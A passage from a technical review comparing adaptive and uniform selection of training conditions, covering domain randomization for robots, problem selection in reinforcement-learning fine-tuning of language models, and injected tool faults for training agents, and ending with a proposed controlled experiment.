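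Adaptive methods still need some tuning, though. Automatic domain randomization needs thresholds and step sizes, and *DeXtreme* set a separate step size for each parameter to make training more stable, which required more tuning. Tiboni and colleagues tuned how fast their distribution could change on each simulated task. Bai and colleagues also had to choose which parameters to widen, which they did by training on different combinations. In simulation, widening the four groups they chose gave 36.8% success on their hardest test, compared with 28.1% for widening all seven.

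Someone still has to choose the ranges for active domain randomization, which limits how much tuning it saves. In a simulated lunar-landing game, Mehta and colleagues first let engine strength vary from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander always hit the ground too fast. The sampler concentrated on these impossible settings because they made the agent behave unusually, and the agent learned badly until the researchers raised the lower limit by hand. They could at least see from the sampler's choices where the problem was. In a similar test, Raparthy and colleagues' version avoided unstable settings, while uniform randomization kept drawing them. When they had adjusted the range carefully beforehand, both methods sampled the harder settings about equally often.

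Both approaches are still in use. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which prepares a humanoid with extra limbs for transfer to hardware, randomizes motor strength within a fixed range of 95 to 105% of normal. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses automatic domain randomization as the standard setup for the *DeXtreme* task in simulation.

An adaptive run can also supply the ranges for fixed randomization. *DeXtreme* lists the ranges its method found; the range for the cube's friction multiplier, for example, grew from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60. Another team with the same hand could train on those ranges without any feedback. OpenAI tried this in simulation by copying the ranges from four stages of an adaptive run and training new policies on each set. The adaptive run reached high success sooner than any of them, and wider fixed ranges took longer to train on. This suggests that growing the range gradually speeds up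 learning, but OpenAI did not test these policies on the real hand. If they worked equally well on the real hand after longer training, a team would need the adaptive method only when the robot or simulator changed enough to make the old ranges unsuitable.

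## Choosing training problems for language models

Hardware trials limit robot studies to a handful of policies. Language models can practise on thousands of problems whose answers a program can check, so researchers have compared selected problems with uniformly drawn ones over dozens of runs. Each problem corresponds to a level in the maze experiments. Selection usually speeds up early training. With the same amount of computation, though, the best-controlled comparisons show gains in final accuracy of under two percentage points, and some careful comparisons found no gain.

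### Groups of answers

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, as in the mathematics section. The standard version then divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two correct answers out of eight, the scores of 0.75 and −0.25 become 1.73 and −0.58. With four correct, they become 1 and −1. The squared scores add up to eight in both cases, so a group's total weight depends only on whether it contains both right and wrong answers, not on how close the success rate is to 0.5.

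In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit on how much one update can improve the model. The limit rises with learnability, p(1 − p), only if the algorithm skips the division. Training on learnable problems may still achieve little, because the actual improvement can fall well below the limit.

### Discarding, measuring and predicting

The simplest way to select problems is dynamic sampling, described earlier, which discards uninformative groups and samples more in their place. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this method and reports reaching the same performance faster with it. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), dynamic sampling accounted for the largest share of *DAPO*'s accuracy gain over GRPO. But such reports usually count updates as steps, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that there can be five times as many sampling steps.

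The groups that dynamic sampling discards would have contributed nothing to the update. If 64 of 256 problems produce mixed groups, the update is larger than a uniform update on random problems but points in the same direction on average, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows. Per rollout, dynamic sampling is therefore close to uniform sampling with a bigger batch and a bigger step.

The extra sampling can be hard to justify when few groups are uninformative. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to judge image quality, and 15.75% of its groups had identical rewards. Replacing them should take about 19% more answers, but dynamic sampling took 87% more, perhaps because it generates whole extra batches to fill a few places. Each pass through the data took 40% longer. The correlation with the reference scores rose by less than 0.01, and the final system uses plain GRPO.

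LILO, the method of Foster and colleagues, measures learnability before training. For each update it takes four times as many problems as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and keeps the quarter with the highest learnability. It works like SFL from the maze benchmarks but finds new problems for every update, because language models badly overfitted a stored set. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the sampling by screening each problem with a few answers and reusing them as part of the group, as described in the mathematics section.

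A third approach predicts success rates from earlier results. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, treat each problem as an arm of a bandit, like a slot machine with an unknown chance of paying out. Their method, MoPPS, works as follows:

1. Every problem starts with a count of one success and one failure.
2. For each problem in a random set of candidates, the method draws a plausible success rate from the probability distribution that the counts imply.
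3. It trains on the problems whose drawn rates are closest to 0.5.
4. It moves the old counts for those problems part of the way back to their starting values, because the model has changed, and adds the new results.

If the model solves a new problem twice in eight attempts, the success count rises from 1 to 3 and the failure count from 1 to 7, for an estimated success rate of 0.3. If the method moves old counts halfway back to their starting values, they fall to 2 and 4 before it adds the next results.

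A problem that the model has never tried and one it has solved in 19 of 38 attempts both have an estimated success rate of 0.5. A formula from *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives a 78% chance that eight new answers to the first problem will include both correct and incorrect ones, and a 99% chance for the second. *ThinkPrior* therefore ranks problems by this chance instead of by the estimated success rate.

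Separate counts for each problem also help little in a short run. With 13,000 problems and 32 per update, training on each problem once takes about 400 updates. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) addresses this with a small model that shares information across problems.

Measuring every problem beforehand would take a lot of sampling. *DISCOVER* (2026) calculates that eight answers to each problem in the training split of a 38,870-problem pool would total 279,864. That is about as many answers as Qu and colleagues generated in an entire training run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

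### Speed in updates, rollouts and hours

Foster and colleagues tested LILO with published training settings, unchanged. One of the training algorithms they used was PPO, which scores answers with a learned prediction of success instead of a group average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, LILO raised the final test accuracy of the small model Rho-Math-1B from 19.1% to 21.8% and reached the baseline's best accuracy in 2.5 times fewer updates.

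Each update took 280 seconds with LILO and 220 without it, so measured in hours, its speed-up was about twofold. But each update used four times as many answers, so LILO needed about 1.6 times as many answers as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. With GRPO on a set of 57,000 problems, final accuracy was 37.1% with LILO and 35.5% without it. LILO reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling in two-thirds as many updates, but needed about 2.7 times as many answers.

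Foster and colleagues reply that the baseline often levelled off at a lower accuracy, so more answers would not have closed the gap. They also point out that the extra sampling matters less when the algorithm already generates many answers, as VinePPO does by completing each partial answer several times to estimate its value. An update with VinePPO took 2,000 seconds without LILO and 2,050 with it, so LILO's 3.2-fold speed-up on MATH, measured in updates, was nearly as large when measured in hours.

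Qu and colleagues compared MoPPS with uniform and dynamic sampling on MATH, using two models that could already solve most of the problems in that dataset. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Uniform | MoPPS | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2% | 48.6% (737,000 rollouts) | 51.8% (737,000) | 52.0% (2,933,000) |
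| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.0% | 59.3% (287,000 rollouts) | 62.2% (287,000) | 62.4% (1,147,000) |

Predicting difficulty clearly used fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. Its lead of about three points over uniform sampling is harder to interpret because performance under uniform sampling collapsed during training. Qu and colleagues suspect this happened because the model's answers became too similar. Different training settings might have prevented the collapse without any problem selection.

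On Countdown, a number puzzle, MoPPS was up to 1.8 times as fast as uniform sampling. Both methods use the same number of rollouts per update, so the speed-up applies to rollouts as well as updates. MoPPS also raised accuracy from 62.3% to 69.1% when PPO generated only one answer per problem. With one answer there are no groups, so avoiding uninformative groups can't be the only benefit of MoPPS.

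### A comparison at equal compute

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest test. The researchers trained six small models on MATH, with up to 60 matched pairs of runs per model, and fixed their hypotheses before each study. Every method had the same limit on generated tokens (words or pieces of words), and discarded answers counted towards it. They also compared methods at equal graphics processor time.

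For each update, the filter draws 24 candidate problems and predicts the model's chance of success on each from the model's internal state after reading the problem. The model then trains on the six problems with predictions closest to 0.5 and two chosen at random. The predictions don't require the model to generate answers, but they lengthen a training run by 9 to 14%.

With the same number of tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same processor time, they gained 1.0 and 0.5 points. Both gains also appeared with new seeds and on 1,543 problems that earlier studies had not used. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool. Choosing eight of the 24 candidates at random did not help, so the gain came from the filter's choice of problems. Dynamic sampling lost 1.8 points because its discarded answers used part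 of the budget.

Most of the benefit came early. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filter's lead over the baseline peaked at 2.6 points after three-sixteenths of the budget and then fell to 0.8. On both models, the filter reached the baseline's final accuracy with 22% fewer tokens. In a separate study with Qwen3-0.6B, the filter led by 1.9 points at the usual budget but by 0.5 at twice that budget, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

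Singh and colleagues also tuned the random baseline, which few of the studies in other fields did. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate raised the accuracy of uniform sampling by 1.9 points, making it equal to the filter at the original rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the rate throughout training hurt both methods, but a rate that started at double and declined to zero brought uniform sampling within half a point of the filter. When both methods used that declining rate, the filter led by only 0.2 points. Changing the learning rate could therefore provide most of the filter's gain. However, Singh and colleagues did not tune the rate for the filter, so a different schedule might restore some of its lead.

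### Studies that found no gain

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-base on 15,000 problems in mathematics, logic and science, with 12 seeds per method. Uniform sampling raised average accuracy by 7.8 points over the untrained model. None of eight methods for selecting or reweighting answers differed significantly from uniform sampling, with average differences ranging from −0.9 to +0.1 points.

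These eight methods act only after the model has generated its answers, and they do not refill the batch. They therefore can't save any rollouts, and the selection methods may discard useful rollouts. One filter kept a group only if two or three of its five answers were correct, although groups with one or four correct answers are informative too. So this part of the study provides little evidence about choosing which problems to attempt.

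Liang and colleagues' other three methods are more relevant because they change how often the model attempts each subject. Their average gains over equal shares of the three subjects were 0.2 to 0.6 points, but none was significant. The largest had a 95% interval of −0.02 to 1.25 points, so gains as large as those on Qwen2.5-1.5B remain possible.

Both of these large studies show that results from a few seeds can easily mislead. In *DataFlex-RL*, the method that led after three seeds was below uniform sampling after 12. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a gain on Qwen3-1.7B with six seeds did not replicate with 18 new ones.

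Fixed curricula have done no better. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* found no consistent benefit from ordering problems by difficulty. It also tested models on longer problems than they had practised on. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, Llama-3.2-1B solved 27% after random sampling and 28% after the easy-to-hard order, while Llama-3.2-3B solved 87% either way. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that an easy-to-hard order helped more on hard logic tasks and a hard-to-easy order helped more on easy ones, but neither matched uniform mixing overall.

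In *Prompt replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) found that reusing problems sped up learning but did not improve final accuracy. Their method stores problems that the model solves 25 to 75% of the time and fills up to three-quarters of each batch from this store. On two model families, accuracy rose faster at first and then levelled off. In two of the three experiments, uniform sampling ran for longer and ended about two points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect they reused problems too often. They ran each setting only once, so the two-point difference could be noise.

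Baroian and Berger's most surprising result was that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did at least as well when trained on the same 32 problems at every update as when trained on the full set of 13,000. Earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards, so they did not rely on this model for their main results. A gain seen with problem selection on such a model may have little to do with which problems were selected.

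Other evidence suggests that a small or fixed set usually isn't enough. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), a model that trained on a random tenth of the problems in each phase reached 68.0%, compared with 69.4% for the full set and 70.3% for an adaptively chosen tenth. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) compared its adaptive method with filters applied once before training. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered baseline reached 32.6%, the fixed filters 34.1% and 34.9%, and the adaptive method 37.9%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed filters did slightly worse than the baseline. But these figures are each method's best score at any point in training, so chance fluctuations can inflate them, and both models belong to the Qwen2.5-Math family.

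| Study | Model and problems | Uniform baseline | Gain in final accuracy | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Rho-Math-1B with PPO, MATH | Published settings | 2.7 points | 2.5× in updates, about 2× in hours |
| Qu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | Collapsed during training | 3.3 points | Up to 1.8× in updates and rollouts, on Countdown |
| Singh and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, MATH | Also run with double the learning rate | 1.7 points at equal tokens, none over the retuned baseline | 22% fewer tokens, about 14% fewer hours |
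| Baroian and Berger | Llama-3.2-3B, 13,000 mathematics problems | Strong published recipe | None | Faster early in training, in hours |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-base, three subjects | 12 seeds | None significant | Not measured |

### Problems never solved and problems already solved

The studies disagree partly because some pools contain more problems that the model never solves, and others more that it always solves.

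Singh and colleagues' filter increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the original learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. The filter helped significantly in four of the five settings where the model's predicted success on the candidates averaged below one half, but helped in none of the seven where the average was higher. Choosing problems with predicted success near 0.5 replaces problems the model almost never solves with easier ones when the pool is hard, but replaces problems it has mastered with harder ones when the pool is easy.

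To test this explanation, they set the filter's target success rate to 0.25 on the two models where it had helped. The filter then selected problems harder than the average candidate, and the gain disappeared. Five of their six advance predictions were correct. The incorrect one concerned Llama-3.2-1B, which did not gain significantly even though its problems were hard for it, so the benefit has appeared only on Qwen models.

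These results show that some informative groups are more useful than others, which the screening arithmetic in the mathematics section doesn't account for. As with the Go1 robot, the benefit came from easier practice, which suggests that a fixed, easier mix of problems might work as well. Singh and colleagues found no gain from filtering by MATH's difficulty labels, but those labels don't measure how difficult a problem is for a particular model.

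Other studies fit the same pattern. Baroian and Berger saw larger early gains with Llama-3.2-3B than with Qwen3-8B, which had fewer problems it never solved. With PPO, LILO cut the number of updates needed by a factor of 2.5 on MATH but 1.9 on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Late in some GSM8K runs, models solved nearly 95% of the training problems, and LILO had trouble finding learnable ones.

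The results of Qu and colleagues don't fit as well. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 77% of a MATH test set before training, and dynamic sampling kept only about a quarter of the problems it tried. The model probably always solved most of the discarded problems, yet selection still improved accuracy. The main reason may be that the baseline collapsed. Harder practice may also help on harder tests, since the largest gain, 6.5 points, was on the difficult AIME24 competition. But AIME24 has only 30 problems, so this gain is about two more correct answers.

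A pool of problems also becomes easier as the model learns. *DAPO* reports that the number of problems the model answered correctly on every attempt kept rising during training. A filter that at first removes problems that are too hard may later mostly remove easy ones, which could explain why the early lead shrinks.

The average reward during uniform training was a better guide to where Singh and colleagues' filter would help than the model's accuracy before training, which did not predict it. A team would therefore need at least a short uniform run to decide whether selection is worth trying.

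## Language-model agents exposed to injected faults

A tool fault occurs partway through a task, unlike a mathematics problem, which is fixed before the model starts work. The agent has to notice the fault, work around it and still finish the task. No published study appears to have trained the same agent on both adaptively chosen and uniformly drawn tool faults with equal budgets. The evidence comes from one experiment that adapts the severity of faults, from evaluations that measure which faults agents handle badly, and from training methods, most of which were tested without a random control.

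### The nearest comparison

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with a method called NoisyAgent. The noise includes vague or contradictory users, and tools that fail, cut off their output or return wrong information. The agent attempts each task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. The method compares success rates with and without each type of noise. Once the gap for a type falls below 5 percentage points, the method makes that type more severe and more frequent.

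They also trained versions without parts of the method and tested them on food-delivery tasks, using the model Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Success on noisy tasks | Success on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Some noisy attempts, fixed severity | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Some noisy attempts, adaptive severity | 21.50% | 22.25% |

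Training with NoisyAgent raised the score by 5.5 points over training without noise. Noise of fixed severity accounted for 4 of those points, and the adaptive schedule added the other 1.5. Judging by the scores, the test had 100 tasks with four attempts each, so 1.5 points is six more successes in 400 attempts, too few to distinguish from chance. Adding noise to every training attempt was worse than adding none. As on the Go1 robot, the mix of easy and hard practice mattered more than adapting to feedback.

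NoisyAgent also increases the types of noise that the agent already handles, rather than those it handles badly, so the experiment provides little evidence about targeting an agent's weaknesses.

### How evaluations choose faults

In *ReliabilityBench*, agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the random faults were all timeouts and 93.75% when they were all rate limits. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gap is four runs.

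In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) drew faults at random, weighted by reported incidents. To set the weights, they classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Explicit errors make up 71% of the resulting mix, and 91% of the faults are permanent. This is tuned randomization, and the mix may overrepresent permanent faults if people report them more often than brief ones.

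Their logs also show that an agent's behaviour changes the mix of faults it encounters. Permanent explicit errors were 66% of the intended mix but 60% of the faults that occurred, while permanent wrong outputs rose from 13% to 29%. Wrong outputs look like successes, so agents kept calling the tools and encountered the same fault again. In 12% of runs, no fault occurred, often because the agent never called a tool.

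*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) changes one tool response at a chosen call and replays the others from a recording. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disrupts messages between agents that work as a team. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call a 40% chance of failing in one of nine ways, with at most five random failures per task.

| Evaluation | Rule for choosing faults | Agents | Results |
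|---|---|---|---|
| *ReliabilityBench* | Random at each call, preset weights | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 94% to 99% success by type |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Random, weighted by reported incidents | Two gpt-oss models in three frameworks | Average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 |
| Mazumder and Lia | One fault at a fixed call | Five agents | 42% to 100% success by type |
| Zhou and colleagues | Scheduled by type and position | Three models in three team structures | 3% to 53% success by team structure |
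| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | Random at each call, plus blocked tools | Seven models | 6% to 34% success by type, for Qwen3-4B |

None of these evaluations uses an agent's earlier results to choose its next fault.

### How much selection could gain

Adaptive selection could find more failures than uniform randomization because failure rates differ between fault types. A third of the AgentCheck scenarios involve results that are stale, contradictory, irrelevant or silently empty, and these scenarios produced 77% of all failures. A tester who drew only from these four types would see a failure in 53% of tests, compared with 23% for uniform draws over all twelve types.

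A fixed mix could achieve that gain for one agent, but agents have different weak points. Llama passed 3 of 10 timeout scenarios, while the other four agents passed all 10. On silently empty results, DeepSeek passed 9 and GPT-4.1 mini passed 1. A tester with a new agent would therefore benefit from looking at early results before choosing more tests.

Training depends on how often a group of attempts contains both successes and failures. The table applies the formula from the mathematics section to the success rates that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B before training. The calculation assumes that all tasks with the same type of failure are equally hard.

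| Type of failure | Success rate | Chance that eight attempts have mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2% | 40% |
| Malformed response | 11.5% | 62% |
| Timeout | 12.4% | 65% |
| Authentication error | 13.5% | 69% |
| Changed parameters or format | 14.9% | 72% |
| Rate limit | 15.2% | 73% |
| Partial data | 20.6% | 84% |
| Stale data | 28.9% | 93% |
| Factual error | 33.8% | 96% |

With equal numbers of each type, 73% of groups would be mixed, so even perfect selection that needed no rollouts of its own would save only 27% of rollouts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the share of mixed groups, so selection could save more. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report that 38% of their training tasks would have given every attempt the same reward if they had rewarded only completed tasks. They reduced this share without selection, by giving partial credit for correct intermediate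 actions.

Some failures call for a redesign instead of more training. In one set of office tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted the message that carries evidence to the final agent. Recovery depended on whether the evidence could still reach that agent by another path. Flat teams succeeded at least 94% of the time, while sequential and hierarchical teams always failed.

### Luck in the scores

An adaptive method needs a score for each fault, and success rates can be misleading scores. Suppose an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a flight but leaves the reservation as it was. One agent rereads the reservation before telling the customer that the change is done, and another does so only afterwards. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference and found that agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those they had already seen the correct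 record, in 27 they saw it later, and in 57 they never saw it.

Even with the same fault and the same agent, the timing differed between repeated runs in 11 of 89 cases. Small changes to the tools matter too. When He, Dong and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

A score based only on success would therefore rate the same fault as harder once the cue was gone. It would also score an agent that never checks the same as one that checks but ignores the result, although the two need different practice. Recording whether the agent saw the evidence, and when, would separate these cases. SSCBench includes a fault only if ordinary tool calls can reveal the truth before the agent first uses the false information. A training pool needs a similar filter, because an agent can't learn to recover from an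 error it has no way to detect.

Randomizing how long a fault lasts makes results depend more on luck. An agent that retries everything looks skilful if the fault happens to clear on the next call, and a sensible agent looks bad if the fault persists. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues reduce this problem by deciding beforehand whether the original tool will keep working, the agent must switch to another, or no path to completing the task remains. An adaptive method that favoured low success rates would concentrate on tasks that can't be completed.

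Luck also affects the comparison of attempts within a group. If one attempt meets three errors and another none, the second may score higher even if the agent acted no better. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) compares groups in which all attempts share a fault schedule with groups in which each has its own. Sharing raised final success under faults from 61.8% to 66.8% over three seeds. The gains on individual seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the main measure of learning speed included zero. If the benefit is real, it comes without any fault selection and is about as large as many gains that researchers attribute to selection.

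### Learning to recover from errors

Several studies train agents on fixed or randomly chosen faults. *PALADIN* (2025) injects seven classes of error into recorded tasks and has a stronger model write the recovery. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) draws uniformly from 16 types of perturbation. Success on clean tasks was about the same whether half or all of the training samples were perturbed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes tools unavailable at random during training. Agents tolerated low error rates, but a 10% rate slowed learning and made it less stable. A random baseline for tool faults therefore needs both its error rate and its mix of fault types tuned.

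Other methods train the agent on its own current mistakes. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) takes a run in which the agent made a bad tool call, adds a diagnosis of the error, and has the agent attempt several recoveries from that point. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, this raised Qwen3-8B's error-recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. *SENTINEL* (2026) also turns failed runs into new training tasks. Both methods are adaptive, but the errors come from the agent instead of being injected from outside. A control trained on recovery from a fixed collection of errors, with the same number of attempts, would show how much using current errors matters.

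Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained agents with a five-phase curriculum that moves on when the agent's behaviour meets set thresholds. On held-out retail tasks with faults, training raised success from 20.1% to 26.4%. The untrained model reached 36.9% when given a list of alternative tools, recovery rules and past recovery rates, and the trained model reached 40.8% with the same information. In their main experiments, they didn't compare the curriculum with a fixed mix of the same faults, and they trained each model only once.

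### Matched simulators and planted bugs

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second language model to write tasks for the agent. The second model's reward is exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²), where p̂ is the share of the agent's attempts that succeed and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from 0.5. The paper reports better validation results on function calling than with a fixed augmented dataset or a baseline called RandomEnv, which presumably generates tasks without this reward. RandomEnv is the closest thing to a random control in these studies. But GenEnv changes whole tasks instead of adding faults to them, and training the second model takes extra computation.

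Software bugs are more like faults, since they spoil something that worked before. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) have one model play two roles. As the injector, it breaks a working program and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it sees the missing tests and tries to repair the code. If a share s of the repair attempts succeed, the injector's reward is:

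- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

This rule favours harder bugs than learnability does. With eight attempts per bug, the expected reward for a valid bug with a true repair rate of p is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8. This reward is highest at a repair rate of about 26%, whereas learnability is highest at 50%.

The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on issues and tests written or selected by people. Self-play did better than training only the solver, using bugs from earlier rounds, but that control lacked both new bugs and bugs matched to the current solver, so either could explain the result. When told simply to introduce a bug, the injector settled into superficial one-line changes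 that taught the solver little. Telling it to remove code or undo past changes worked better, and a designer can choose those instructions without feedback.

A frozen injector that kept producing new bugs would be a better control. *SWE-growth* (2026) compares examples from a frozen injector and a trained one. In one project, the student model fixed each injector's bug in two of four attempts. A teacher model fixed the frozen injector's bug in one of four attempts and the trained injector's bug in all four, so the student had more to learn from the teacher's attempts on the trained injector's bug. These are single examples and can't establish an average advantage.

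### What long runs change

Scoring faults takes far more work when each attempt is a long conversation. The retail training set of Chen, Nguyen and colleagues has 937 tasks, and pairing each task with each of the nine failure types gives 8,433 pairs. Eight attempts at each pair would take 67,464 rollouts, about as many as NoisyAgent uses in 33 updates. By the time the scoring was finished, the agent would have changed and many scores would be out of date.

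With fewer attempts, the scores are unreliable. Suppose two faults have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.1. After four attempts at each, there is a 32% chance that the first fault's measured rate is no closer to 0.5 than the second's. After eight attempts at each, the chance is 10%. Guo and colleagues prove that this chance is at most 4 exp(−2d²n/9), where n is the number of attempts at each fault and d is the difference between the two true rates' distances from 0.5. Here d is 0.4, so the bound is below 5% only when n is at least 124. An adaptive method for long tasks would therefore have to combine results from similar faults, as some methods do for mathematics problems.

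Faults late in a run are also hard to score because few runs reach them. In the experiments of Iannillo and colleagues, the median run under faults made only two tool calls, so a fault scheduled for the fifth call would rarely have occurred. Starting from a saved state, as in the mathematics section, would require saving both the conversation and the database. It would also avoid repeating the earlier steps, which makes scoring faster for both adaptive and random methods.

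### An experiment to settle the question

A good test would use one small open model, simulated service tasks and a large set of recoverable tool faults. In every arm that uses faults, half the attempts at each task would be clean, and the noisy attempts would share a fault schedule. Only the supply of faults would differ:

| Arm | Faults used in training |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Uniform | Every type, tool and timing equally likely |
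| Tuned | A fixed mix and error rate chosen in short pilot runs |
| Adaptive | Mostly faults with an estimated success rate near 0.5, plus one in five drawn uniformly |
| Replayed | The recorded sequence from an adaptive run with another seed |
| Shuffled | The same recorded faults in random order |

The replayed arm is the control that the terrain benchmark lacked. If the adaptive arm did better than the replayed arm, feedback would be the reason. A gap between the replayed and shuffled arms would show the effect of the order of faults, and a gap between the shuffled and uniform arms would show the effect of their mix. Comparing the adaptive and tuned arms would show whether a team should build the adaptive method.

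Each arm would get the same number of generated tokens, including those for scoring, discarded attempts and pilot runs. The study should also report processor hours and tool calls, because the arms may rank differently on those measures. Each arm would also get the same number of trials for tuning its learning rate, run on seeds that the final comparison doesn't use.

The number of final runs needed depends on how noisy training is. The three differences between matched seeds in *Luck Is Not Skill* have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. With similar noise, about 21 matched runs per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Three differences are too few to make this estimate reliable, so it should be checked in a pilot.

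The main measure would be mean success on uniformly drawn recoverable faults. The study should also report success on clean tasks, success on fault types left out of training, and mean success on the worst 5% of faults (CVaR), with one set of runs to identify those faults and another to score them. Testing at 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the budget would show whether the adaptive method ends with higher success or only learns faster. The logs should record whether each fault occurred and when the agent could first have noticed it.

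A further experiment could repeat the uniform, tuned and adaptive arms with a pool in which only one fault in ten is recoverable. This would test the condition that mattered most in the grid-world experiments. The tuned arm should be allowed to exclude unrecoverable faults with a simple check, such as whether any working tool can still supply the missing information.
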